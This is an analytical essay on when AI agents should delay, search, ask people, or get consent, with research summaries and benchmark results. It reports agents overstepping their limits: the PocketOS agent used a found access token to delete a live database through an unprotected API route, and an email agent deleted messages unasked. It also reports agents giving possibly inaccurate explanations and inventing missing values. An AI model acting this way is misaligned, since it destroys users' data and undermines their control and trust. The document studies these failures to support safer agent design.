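Paying today has a positive expected value, so a simple cost-benefit test would recommend it. Waiting is worth €1,000 more, because half the time it saves her €2,000. She need not dislike risk for this to hold. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *U* is what the act turns out to be worth, and not acting is worth 0, then

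option value = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max{E[*U*], 0}

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the news, and the second is the result of choosing without it. The first is never smaller than the second, because someone who has the news can always ignore it.

Waiting loses its advantage if any one of the conditions behind it is missing. If the deposit were refundable, paying today would also be worth €3,000 on average and would secure the machine. If no news were due on Friday, she would face the same gamble then as now. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise treats uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as necessary for waiting to have this advantage.

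Waiting can also be irreversible, because someone else may buy the machine. If there is a 50% chance that it sells before Friday, waiting is worth only €1,500, and she should pay today. The news still has an option value of €500, because waiting until Friday and paying without it would be worth €1,000. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows why a positive option value isn't enough to justify waiting. Acting now has to be compared with the full value of waiting, which includes the chance to act later. In this example, the two are equal when the chance of losing the machine is one in three.

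Fisher's formula is the same as the formula for the value of asking a faultless person in the off-switch game. But here the better information comes with time, not from a person, so irreversibility alone is a reason to delay but not necessarily to involve anybody. An agent that knows about the order could wait until Friday, check the result, and then decide whether to pay. It needs the owner if she is the only one who knows that an order is pending, or if nobody can trust the agent's estimate of the odds.

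### Learning when mistakes are permanent

The deposit calculation assumes that the probabilities are known. An agent in a new job often has to learn which acts are dangerous. The usual way is to try things and see what happens, which works only if the agent can recover from its errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what an agent can do if it may consult a *mentor*, a person who shows the agent what they would do in its situation. The paper defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error as well as a large disaster.

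In most learning theory, an agent collects a payoff at each step and tries to make the sum large, so a bad day can be offset by many good ones. In this model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all its steps is the product of these payoffs:

chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

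If an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each act, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 acts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and later successes cannot raise that figure.

Plaut and colleagues define the agent's *regret* as its mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They want the total regret over the whole run to approach zero as *T* grows, which is much stricter than wanting the average regret per act to approach zero. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of acts on which it asks the mentor for help approaches zero.

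The paper's first theorem shows that no method can guarantee both in general. For any agent whose share of questions goes to zero, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1. In these environments, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe, but the agent is almost certain to cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two acts is perfectly safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and asking about one section reveals nothing about the rest. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions the agent asks, so it has to guess in most sections, but more slowly than the number of acts it takes, so the tiny risks add up.

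Suppose there are a million acts, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and a wrong choice carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The agent has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections. It faces about 900,000 acts in those sections and gets half of them wrong. Its chance of getting through all 450,000 wrong choices safely is about 1 in 77,000.

This worst case is built so that experience in one place is useless in another. The second theorem covers environments where experience carries over. Plaut and colleagues give a method for these environments in which both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor go to zero. The agent keeps a set of rules that the mentor might be following, and gives less weight to those that don't match the mentor's answers. It usually acts on a rule chosen according to these weights, but occasionally asks the mentor at random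 to keep testing the rules. It also asks when it is about to take an act that the mentor has not shown it in a similar enough situation. The rules keep wrong acts rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous any one wrong act can be.

The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- What the mentor did in a similar situation must be nearly as safe as what they would do now. The closer the situations, the smaller the difference must be.
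- The agent must know a set of possible rules that includes the mentor's, and that set must be simple enough to learn from examples. "Accept any deposit up to some limit" is such a set, with the limit left to learn, provided that the cases don't cluster too tightly around the limit.
- The mentor must follow a fixed rule and be available whenever the agent asks.
- The mentor should almost always be safe, because the guarantee only says that the agent will do nearly as well. With a reckless mentor, zero regret is worth little.

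The agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, even afterwards, and learns only from the mentor's answers. This is realistic, because you can't tell how risky a payment was from the fact that it went well.

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may not get much done. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn high rewards. The agent acts in a world with infinitely many possible situations, and nobody resets it after an error. The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent can't tell which is which without help.

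Many earlier guarantees measure only how well the agent does from its current state, so an agent can meet them even after a mistake it can't undo. The 2025 paper starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and compares their total reward. The agent's average shortfall and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero over time. The proof works by reduction. It modifies an ordinary learning method so that it asks the mentor for its feedback and also asks in unfamiliar situations. It then shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

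The agent must notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation, but it doesn't need a full account of what makes two situations alike. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat them as different. Plaut and colleagues think detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than describing them all, though far from trivial.

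These theorems describe what happens in the long run, which can be very long. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, then under the 2024 paper's bound, cutting the share of questions to a tenth would take about 10⁴² times as many acts. The 2025 method for avoiding catastrophe reduces this to about 10²² times as many. A real agent might do far better than these worst-case bounds, but a workshop can't use the proofs to predict how many questions it will get this year.

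### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car-rental firms. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), draws on the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

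Crane described 30 hours of disruption. PocketOS had lost three months of reservations and, as far as he could see, its backups on the volume. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. The guess it described was wrong, and the explanation itself may also be inaccurate, because language models can misreport why they acted.

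Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why nothing stopped the agent. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account, far more than the task required. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried out the deletion immediately with no option to undo it.

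Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane. By Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement, the deletion was not irreversible, but it was hard to recover from because Crane needed someone at another company to restore the data. Restoring the database also did not make up for the hours a rental firm had spent without its bookings.

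Crane called for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. Railway (2026) instead announced that deletions through its programming interface would now also wait 48 hours, so that an agent could no longer wipe out data with one command. Crane's step would require someone to be available before every deletion, even harmless ones. Railway's delay lets the work continue, but it only helps if someone or something notices the mistake within two days. PocketOS's outage was obvious, but a small firm that deletes an archive it opens once a year for its tax return might not notice in time.

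### Delays, staging and backups

Engineers can make many acts reversible without having a person approve each one. They can delay a command's effect, as with Railway's deletions or a mail program that holds each message for 30 seconds. Staging collects changes in a place where they don't yet take effect. A backup lets the agent make a change immediately and restore the old version later.

*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that records the state of a file, configuration or database before an agent overwrites or deletes it. The agent can then try a change within the user's own systems and restore the recorded state if the change fails. But this can't unsend an email, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible acts that affect outsiders.

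*Cordon* (2026) combines backups with staging. The system can roll back the agent's changes to local files and data, and it holds messages and other outside effects in a queue. It then checks the whole batch against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policies. If the batch passes, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the queue. If it fails, the system can undo the changes, and nothing in the queue goes out. After release, the system can only try to compensate for a mistake. For the workshop, the agent might draft offers to ten sellers, and a program might check that together they don't commit the owner to buying ten machines.

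The check can be automatic, but it catches only the problems its rules cover. A program that adds up ten offers may not flag that one goes to a seller the owner has sworn never to deal with again.

A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, because it offers no protection if the agent can delete it along with the database. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the system must confirm that it has saved the earlier state before the act goes ahead. If it can't confirm this, it treats the act as though there were no backup. In the PocketOS case, Railway already had a delay in place, but the agent reached the data by a route that lacked it.

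Backups may prevent few interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed their recorded runs as if the system had backed up private files before the agent added to them. In the harmless runs, this cut approval requests from 1,904 to 1,903. Only 15 of the 59 recorded additions to files met their conditions, and 14 of those were in runs under attack. Backups would presumably help more with an agent that mostly edits private documents.

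Few current systems can undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was even rarer. One difficulty is working out what to undo. If an agent learns in June that a supplier's account number was false in March, it needs a record of every payment that relied on that number. Most of the surveyed systems keep no such record.

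### What a more capable agent changes

A more capable agent predicts consequences better. It might have checked which database the volume held, or worked out that a deposit could wait until Friday. It may also be better at repairs, such as removing its own edit from a file while keeping a colleague's. But some uncertainty doesn't depend on skill, since even the best agent doesn't know before Friday whether the customer will place the order.

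Better agents also get more work. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each act has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 acts without one. If it becomes ten times safer, at 99.99% per act, but performs 10,000 acts, its chance is still about 37%. If its owner then lets it sign contracts as well as pay deposits, each failure costs more.

Safety is also harder to demonstrate when an agent performs many irreversible acts. To have a 99% chance of performing 1,000 of them without a failure, the agent needs a failure rate of no more than about one in 100,000. A firm whose agent performs 1,000 a year would need about 300 years without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent is that reliable.

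Reducing the number of irreversible acts is often more practical than making the agent safer on each one. If delays, staging and backups make 900 of 1,000 irreversible acts safely reversible, an agent that is 99.9% safe on each of the remaining 100 has about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Without those measures, the agent would need to be 99.99% safe on each of the 1,000 acts to have the same chance.

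## Facts that only a person can supply

If the workshop's agent had known that a large order might arrive on Friday, it could have waited until then without consulting anyone. The owner had discussed the order only by phone, so the agent would have found no reason to wait even if it had read every file in the workshop. Other facts it lacks are in a folder of old invoices, and asking the owner about those would waste her time. The agent has to choose between searching further and asking, often without knowing whether the files contain the answer.

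### Four kinds of missing information

A missing fact may be on record but hard to find, or someone may know it without having written it down. It may be *tacit*, meaning the person who knows it can't fully put it into words. Or it may be a preference someone hasn't formed yet.

| Missing information | Case from the workshop | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded but not yet found | How much current the electricity supply can deliver, which is in an electrician's old certificate | Search |
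| Known but never written down | The order that may arrive on Friday | Ask a direct question |
| Tacit | Which sellers the owner would distrust | Show her a seller's messages and ask what she thinks |
| Not yet settled | Whether an automatic tool changer is worth another €1,500 to her | Explain or show examples, then ask |

An agent may also ask for permission, which calls for a different kind of reply than a request for facts. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for messages from agents to people. Under this standard, a person answers a request for permission with yes or no, a request to clear up an ambiguity by choosing between options, and a request for missing information with text, data or a file.

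Agents sometimes fail to use facts that are already recorded. *ACCORD* (2026) examines failed runs of an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. In some, the agent found the right note or document but assumed what it contained instead of opening it. In others, it had read the fact but didn't use it.

When nobody has written a fact down, the reason is often that it is new. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, list five reasons why an organisation's records can mislead an agent that plans its work:

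- Staff know a standing rule that the records omit, such as that the vans hold 60 crates at most.
- Something has gone wrong today, such as a truck breaking down.
- New information has arrived, such as a larger order from a hotel chain.
- Someone has changed a rule or a price and the records haven't caught up.
- The record is wrong, as when it still lists a nurse for checks that her lapsed certificate no longer covers.

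In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that no central office can gather all useful knowledge. Much of it concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and the people who have it are scattered. An agent that plans from a company's database has a similar limitation.

Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on, because a direct question may get a misleading answer. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of it as a gap between what people can do and what they can readily state. Suppose the workshop owner can tell from a few messages that a seller is hiding something. If the agent asks for her rule, she may say that she avoids people who won't send photographs, and the agent will then trust a dishonest seller who sends them. It would do better to show her this seller's messages. If it needs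 something more general, it can ask her to compare several sellers and say what sets them apart. Builders of expert systems, an older kind of AI program, used such comparisons to draw out what specialists knew, according to the same paper.

The tool changer is a different case because the owner doesn't have an answer yet. She changes tools by hand about 40 times a day and has never added up the time. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They could state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

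Saracay and colleagues then tested five models as shopping assistants. Their simulated shoppers formed a preference only after the right question, example or explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the shopper's full preferences from the start, it found the right item 94% of the time. When it had to draw them out over five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28% of the time, and no model exceeded 56% in any type of shop. The simulated shoppers never changed their minds, so real shoppers may be harder to help.

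An agent that helps someone form a preference also influences it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews research in which asking people for their preferences changes those preferences. "Would you like to save 40 minutes a day?" and "Would you like to add €1,500 to the bill?" describe the same tool changer, and the owner might answer yes to one and no to the other. The agent should put the cost and the benefit in the same question.

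### When to search and when to ask

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that doesn't know whether the fact it needs is on record. Let *p* be the chance that the fact is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ)

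The numerator is the chance that the fact is there, the first *k* searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first *k* searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they all miss it. Suppose the agent looks for the electrician's certificate with *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search finds it |
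|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |

Each failed search makes it less likely that the certificate is there, so another search is worth less. The agent also has to consider four penalties: *c* for each search, *w* for each period of delay, κ for interrupting the person with a question, and η for the time she spends answering. She is available in each period with probability *a*, so the agent waits 1/*a* periods for her on average.

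If the agent has nothing else to do, Wang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough to describe its best plan. It searches until it has failed a certain number of times, and then asks. While it waits for a reply it may go on searching, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Continuing to search while she is unavailable is worthwhile as long as

q(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

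The bracketed term is what a successful search saves at that stage, which is her time plus the rest of the wait. If delay and answering each have a weight of 1, a search has a weight of 0.1, and she is available half the time, then a successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. With the chances in the table, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

How long the agent should search before asking the person depends on the penalty assigned to interrupting her. It should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. At a penalty of 60, it would stop searching sooner if it had already asked, because a successful search could no longer spare her the interruption.

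In the model, under a range of conditions, having other work to do is a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner, even though it could keep busy without the answer. For example, if the agent still has to work out the cost of transporting each milling machine, it can ask about the electricity supply now and the owner can reply while it does the sums. Searching for the answer would use time it needs for those sums. If it had already finished them, it would lose nothing by searching first.

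In one example, there is a 50% chance that the fact is somewhere the agent can search, and a single search will find it if it is there. An agent with no other work should search first, so the person has to answer half the time. An agent with one unit of other work left should ask first and search only if the person is unavailable, which raises the chance that the person answers to 75%. A manager who preferred agents that rarely ask would choose the wrong plan in the second case.

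### Several agents, one person

Now suppose the owner has three agents and can answer one question per period. The machine agent needs to know about the electricity supply. Its task is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but a search has a 75% chance of finding the answer. A second agent is ordering steel and needs to know which grade a customer prefers. Its delay cost is 1, and a search has a 10% chance of succeeding. A third is booking a van and needs a date that only the owner knows. Its delay cost is 0.5. The numbers come from Wang and colleagues, who calculate the lowest expected total cost for each question the owner might answer first.

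| Question she answers first | Machine and steel agents only | All three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | 6.10 | 7.65 |
| Steel grade | 6.14 | 7.36 |
| Van date | – | 7.86 |

With two agents, she should answer the urgent question first. Adding the van booking reverses the order, although the other two tasks haven't changed. If she deals with the steel while the machine agent searches, that agent will probably find its answer and leave her free for the van. If she starts with the electricity supply, the steel agent will probably still need her, and the van has to wait. No priority score calculated for each task separately can give the right order in both cases.

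An exact solution soon becomes impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues solve each task alone and each pair of tasks together. The pair's result minus the two separate results is the penalty added by sharing a person. If two agents can do nothing but wait, with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. Their method adds up these pairwise penalties and picks the next step with the lowest estimated total.

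On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking the most urgent question first, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Most of this gain comes from choosing well when each agent should search. The full method saved only about 1% more than a version that made those choices but ignored the competition for the person's attention. That competition matters more when there are more agents, and with 48 tasks the extra saving was 12%.

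In another experiment, agents running GPT-6.1 Sol chose suppliers for a scripted manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, the full method cost 11% less than the version that ignored competition, but the saving varied widely across the ten cases. The agents read every document correctly, so this experiment tested the scheduling but not the searching.

In practice, *p* and α are estimates. When Wang and colleagues gave their method wrong values for these or for the person's availability, its average cost stayed within 1% of the optimum, though in the worst case it was 10% higher. The model also assumes that an agent never acts on a guess and always recognises the right answer when it finds it. Agents searching real company records don't reliably do either.

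### Better agents and better records

A better agent raises α, because it is more likely to find a fact that is there. But however often it searches, its chance of success can't exceed *p*:

chance of finding the fact within *k* searches = *p* × (1 − (1 − α)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, three searches find the certificate 52.5% of the time. A perfect searcher finds it on the first try 60% of the time and still has to ask a person in the other 40% of cases. It can ask sooner, though, because one failed search shows that the certificate isn't there.

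In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) measured something close to α. They work for Eon, which developed the benchmark. It generates a fictional firm's sales records, support tickets and phone calls. In one question, a customer's contract shows a service credit of 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to 15%. The agent has to find that promise among the customer's 23 calls and then count the months. All the evidence was available, so an agent that failed had either not found it or not understood it.

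The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, answered 18 of 24 attempts correctly. The best agent running GPT-6 Astra answered 13, and none running the other four models answered more than 6. Two questions drew only one correct answer in 72 attempts. One of them was which of several similar renewal offers a customer had signed, which could be determined only from the dates. On these two questions, the strongest models made fewer searches than on any others and never declined to answer. They appear to have found a plausible value and seen no reason to keep searching or ask, a mistake that the search-or-ask model rules out.

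Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written store of what employees learn in their first weeks, such as which system holds the official figure. This would raise α for facts that the records indicate only indirectly, and *p* for facts that they don't contain. People rarely have time to write everything down, but software can record some of it for them. *Hivemind* (2026) describes a system in which colleagues' AI agents remember the decisions and reasons that come up in their work, and can query one another's memories. The paper calls these records traces of tacit knowledge, not the whole of it.

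A capable agent may also be able to infer facts that nobody has recorded. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* cites work by Cho and colleagues in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour. An agent might learn from ten years of the owner's replies to sellers which messages put her off. This is an objection to treating *p* as a fixed property of the records, because a stronger agent can use evidence that a weaker one cannot.

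Inference works best when the present resembles the past. An agent could infer the standing rule about 60 crates, because every past delivery followed it, but it couldn't infer that a truck broke down this morning or that an order may come on Friday. Inference also needs enough examples, and the owner has bought few milling machines. Even when it works, it gives the agent a probability. Benavoli and colleagues showed how an agent that keeps only its best estimate of someone's tastes stops consulting them. A good inference can still make the question quicker to answer: "You usually avoid sellers who won't allow a visit. Should I drop this one?"

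Giving the agent wider access to private data is another way to raise *p*. If the workshop recorded the owner's phone calls, the agent could learn about the pending order without asking her. It would also hear about her customers' plans, her family's problems and her doctor's advice, from people who never agreed to share them with an agent. If an attacker hijacked the agent, all of this could leak, and no one could undo the leak. Asking the owner whether any large orders are pending reveals one fact and takes her a few seconds.

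Access is therefore easier to justify when the records are narrow and the agent will use them often. An order book might save her a question every day, while years of personal messages might spare her only one, about a milling machine. Even with access to all her records, the agent couldn't learn what she thinks of a tool changer she hasn't considered yet.

### Do agents notice that a fact is missing?

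An agent can choose between searching and asking only if it realises that it lacks information. Older agents often didn't ask even when they realised this. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing values that a tool required.

Agents have improved quickly at noticing gaps that stop their work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or obscured. A database question might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing or unclear facts. In April 2026, the best of four models solved 24% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 75–89% when the models had all the facts. By 5 December, Muse Wonder 1.0 led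 Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench* leaderboard with about 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 77%.

Most of those gaps become visible only once work has begun. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the databases, but only 11% when it could ask questions without looking at them. An agent that has to ask all its questions before starting will miss many of the gaps.

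Agents also do fairly well when they are told to ask questions before they build anything. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) adapted 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and had agents question a simulated client first. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and 67% of its programs passed every test.

In both benchmarks, the agent is told that someone is available to answer questions, and the missing facts mostly concern what it has to produce. Agents are much worse at noticing a missing restriction, because they can finish the job without it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 48 tasks with different pieces of information removed, and ran each model in four harnesses. With full instructions, agents completed 77% of tasks and almost always kept to the rules. Without the goal,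 they completed 14%. Without a restriction, such as a ban on opening protected files, they still completed 77.5% but complied with the missing restriction in only 5% of runs.

A careful agent might have asked before opening the files, though nobody can blame it for breaking a rule it never saw. Huang and colleagues estimated how success rates would have changed if a person had fully answered every question the agents asked. The rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a restriction was missing, because agents rarely asked about restrictions. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in about 27% of runs in one harness and 9–11% in the other three, so a developer may be able to make agents ask more often without a better model.

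*A2H* would have an agent contact a person when its confidence in the next step falls below a set level. This won't help when the agent lacks a fact but remains confident. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that didn't know about an undocumented agreement between two parts of a program. The code contained no sign of the agreement, and the agent confidently submitted tidy work that failed every test. For important actions, a fixed list of questions to settle beforehand is safer than waiting for the agent's confidence to drop.

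Agents that do ask often ask the wrong question. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, only 24% of the 609 questions agents asked were about something the user had left out. More than half were about things the user had already said.

Tang and colleagues measured this more precisely by calculating what each missing fact was worth. They took the best plan an agent could make without knowing whether the fact was true, and worked out how badly that plan could turn out. If the same plan is best either way, the fact is worth nothing. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so the agent gains nothing by asking for it. But the price of maltose does change the recipe. Many of the useful facts had a counterpart that sounded just as important but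 made no difference to the plan.

Before submitting their first plans, three of the four models tested had learned 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the twins. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions and learned almost nothing. Even the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced a first plan that nobody could carry out in 58% of the 43 tasks. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned only 37% of the useful facts. The simulated person answers only questions about specific objects, which makes the test strict in one respect. A real dispatcher would probably respond to "Is anything unusual today?", though only with what came to mind.

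People also leave out facts when they respond to an agent's mistakes. Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play a user who holds facts the agent lacks. After a faulty plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without supplying the fact that would have fixed it. A simulated user with no special tuning did this only 7% of the time, so benchmarks that rely on one may overstate how well agents would recover with real users. If the workshop owner replies "No, not that one" to a proposed machine, her agent still has no information about the electricity supply, and its next choice may fail for the same reason.

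## Permission when every fact is known

Suppose the workshop's agent now has all the facts. It knows what the electricity supply can deliver, that the large order came through on Friday, and that the owner would gladly pay €1,500 for an automatic tool changer. It has found the machine she would pick. The instruction to "find and buy" still doesn't authorize it to sign the two-year contract, because the debt would be the owner's and she hasn't agreed to it.

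Many moral and legal rules forbid an act unless a particular person consents. *Permissive consent*, a philosophical paper on the nature of consent, points out that this person has discretion over whether to lift the rule, and may use it on a whim or against their own interests. The owner may turn down the best machine on the market because she dislikes the seller's tie, so no amount of information about the machine can show that she has allowed the purchase.

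Doctors have long worked under such a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that the rule gives a single patient with no expertise a veto over treatment that many physicians recommend. Some reasons for the rule depend on the doctor's skill. If patients need a veto because they usually judge their own good better than a doctor does, they need it less as doctors, or algorithms, get better at judging it. Other reasons apply however skilled the doctor is, such as the idea that nobody should be under another person's arbitrary control. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds isn't making a medical mistake that a better doctor could correct.

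An agent can exceed its permission without doing any damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. Emily lost nothing she wanted, but she had only asked for suggestions.

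### Express, implied and predicted consent

| Kind of consent | What it rests on | Case from the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Her words, or a clear act such as a signature | She writes "Pay the €2,000 deposit" |
| Implied | What her words, the agent's role or custom reasonably cover | Paying the deposit includes paying the bank's €3 fee |
| Predicted | A forecast of what she would say | She has never mentioned insuring this machine, but she insured the last two |

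The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, recognises both express and implied authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that courts can infer authority from the parties' behaviour, the agent's position, or what an express instruction reasonably involves. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), the agent must also reasonably believe that the principal has consented. In its example, a principal asks for an urgent delivery without saying how to send it, and the agent probably has implied authority to choose an expensive courier.

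Silence can express consent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this tacit consent and says it requires a clear choice without coercion. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and doesn't protest has consented, by a convention both of them know. An agent that announces "I will pay at five o'clock unless you object" may get consent if the owner reads the message and has agreed to this arrangement. If she is on a plane with her phone off, the agent can't infer consent from her silence.

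With predicted consent, which philosophers usually call hypothetical consent, she has done nothing that conveys a yes. The line between predicted and implied consent is not sharp, because an agent also has to infer what an instruction covers, but with implied consent it is interpreting something she did. Insuring two earlier machines might amount to a custom if she left the arrangements to the agent both times, but it is weaker evidence if she chose each policy herself.

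The agent may also need consent from someone other than the owner. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of an agent that posts a picture of its user with her friends, who also have to agree. Similarly, the workshop's owner may be unable to permit her agent to send a customer's confidential drawings to a seller to check that the machine is precise enough.

### Do models notice what a request covers?

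Pochampally's *DelegationBench* has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for information or refuse. The core is 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 PM; one user has asked for that, while the other has only asked to hear about calendar conflicts. The other 60 scenarios are checks, for example on whether a model reacts to the words "permanently delete" even when the file is disposable.

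Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. The table shows how much less often they chose to act when each feature changed, averaged over the 12 pairs for that feature.

| What changed within the pair | Change in how often models acted |
|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | Down 78 to 100 percentage points |
| The action became irreversible | Down 17 to 63 points |
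| A mistake became more costly | Down 0 to 65 points |
| Other people would see the result | Between 17 points down and 2 points up |

When the user had not requested the action, every model nearly always declined to take it. Three computer-science students who labeled the same scenarios were less strict. They voted to act 81% of the time when the user had requested the action and 53% of the time when the user had not. In 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, most of the students would still have acted. Perhaps they took the request to imply consent, while the models treated it as a limit.

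The models' agreement with the students ranged from 51% to 73%, but this figure is a poor measure of judgement. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that checked for risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' answers shifted in the intended direction in 46–71% of them. Presenting the same choice in five equivalent formats also changed one model's rate of acting by up to 52.5 percentage points.

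Every model also asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by turning 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and no proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask in 47.5% of its judgements, but it asked in only 4.2% of the tasks. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because the models also had to devise the action themselves, answer in another format, and think of permission without a reminder. It does show that a model's judgement that it should ask first is weak evidence that it will.

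When a model did ask, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." That was enough for 97.5% of simple permission questions but only a third of questions about timing, because a yes doesn't answer a question like "Shall I send it now or on Monday?"

The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave three of them policies that stated when to act and when to ask, and they were right in 97–100% of cases. Their few errors were all needless questions. They also made the right decision at all 17 points tested in simulated retail tasks with working tools.

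These results come from short, invented scenarios, and the students agreed with one another only moderately. Pochampally also found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility changed something else as well, such as whether the task could succeed. In the pairs that changed nothing else, higher stakes lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting by 12 points instead of 42, and Claude Opus 4.8's by 100. The effect of a narrower request is much less doubtful, because the pairs that tested it kept the context and the action the same.

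### Agents that exceed their instructions

The access token that PocketOS's agent found gave it the ability to delete a storage volume, but not permission. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and turned them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks. For each task, they specified what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which acts fall outside the request. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. The test environment doesn't block unauthorized acts, and the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

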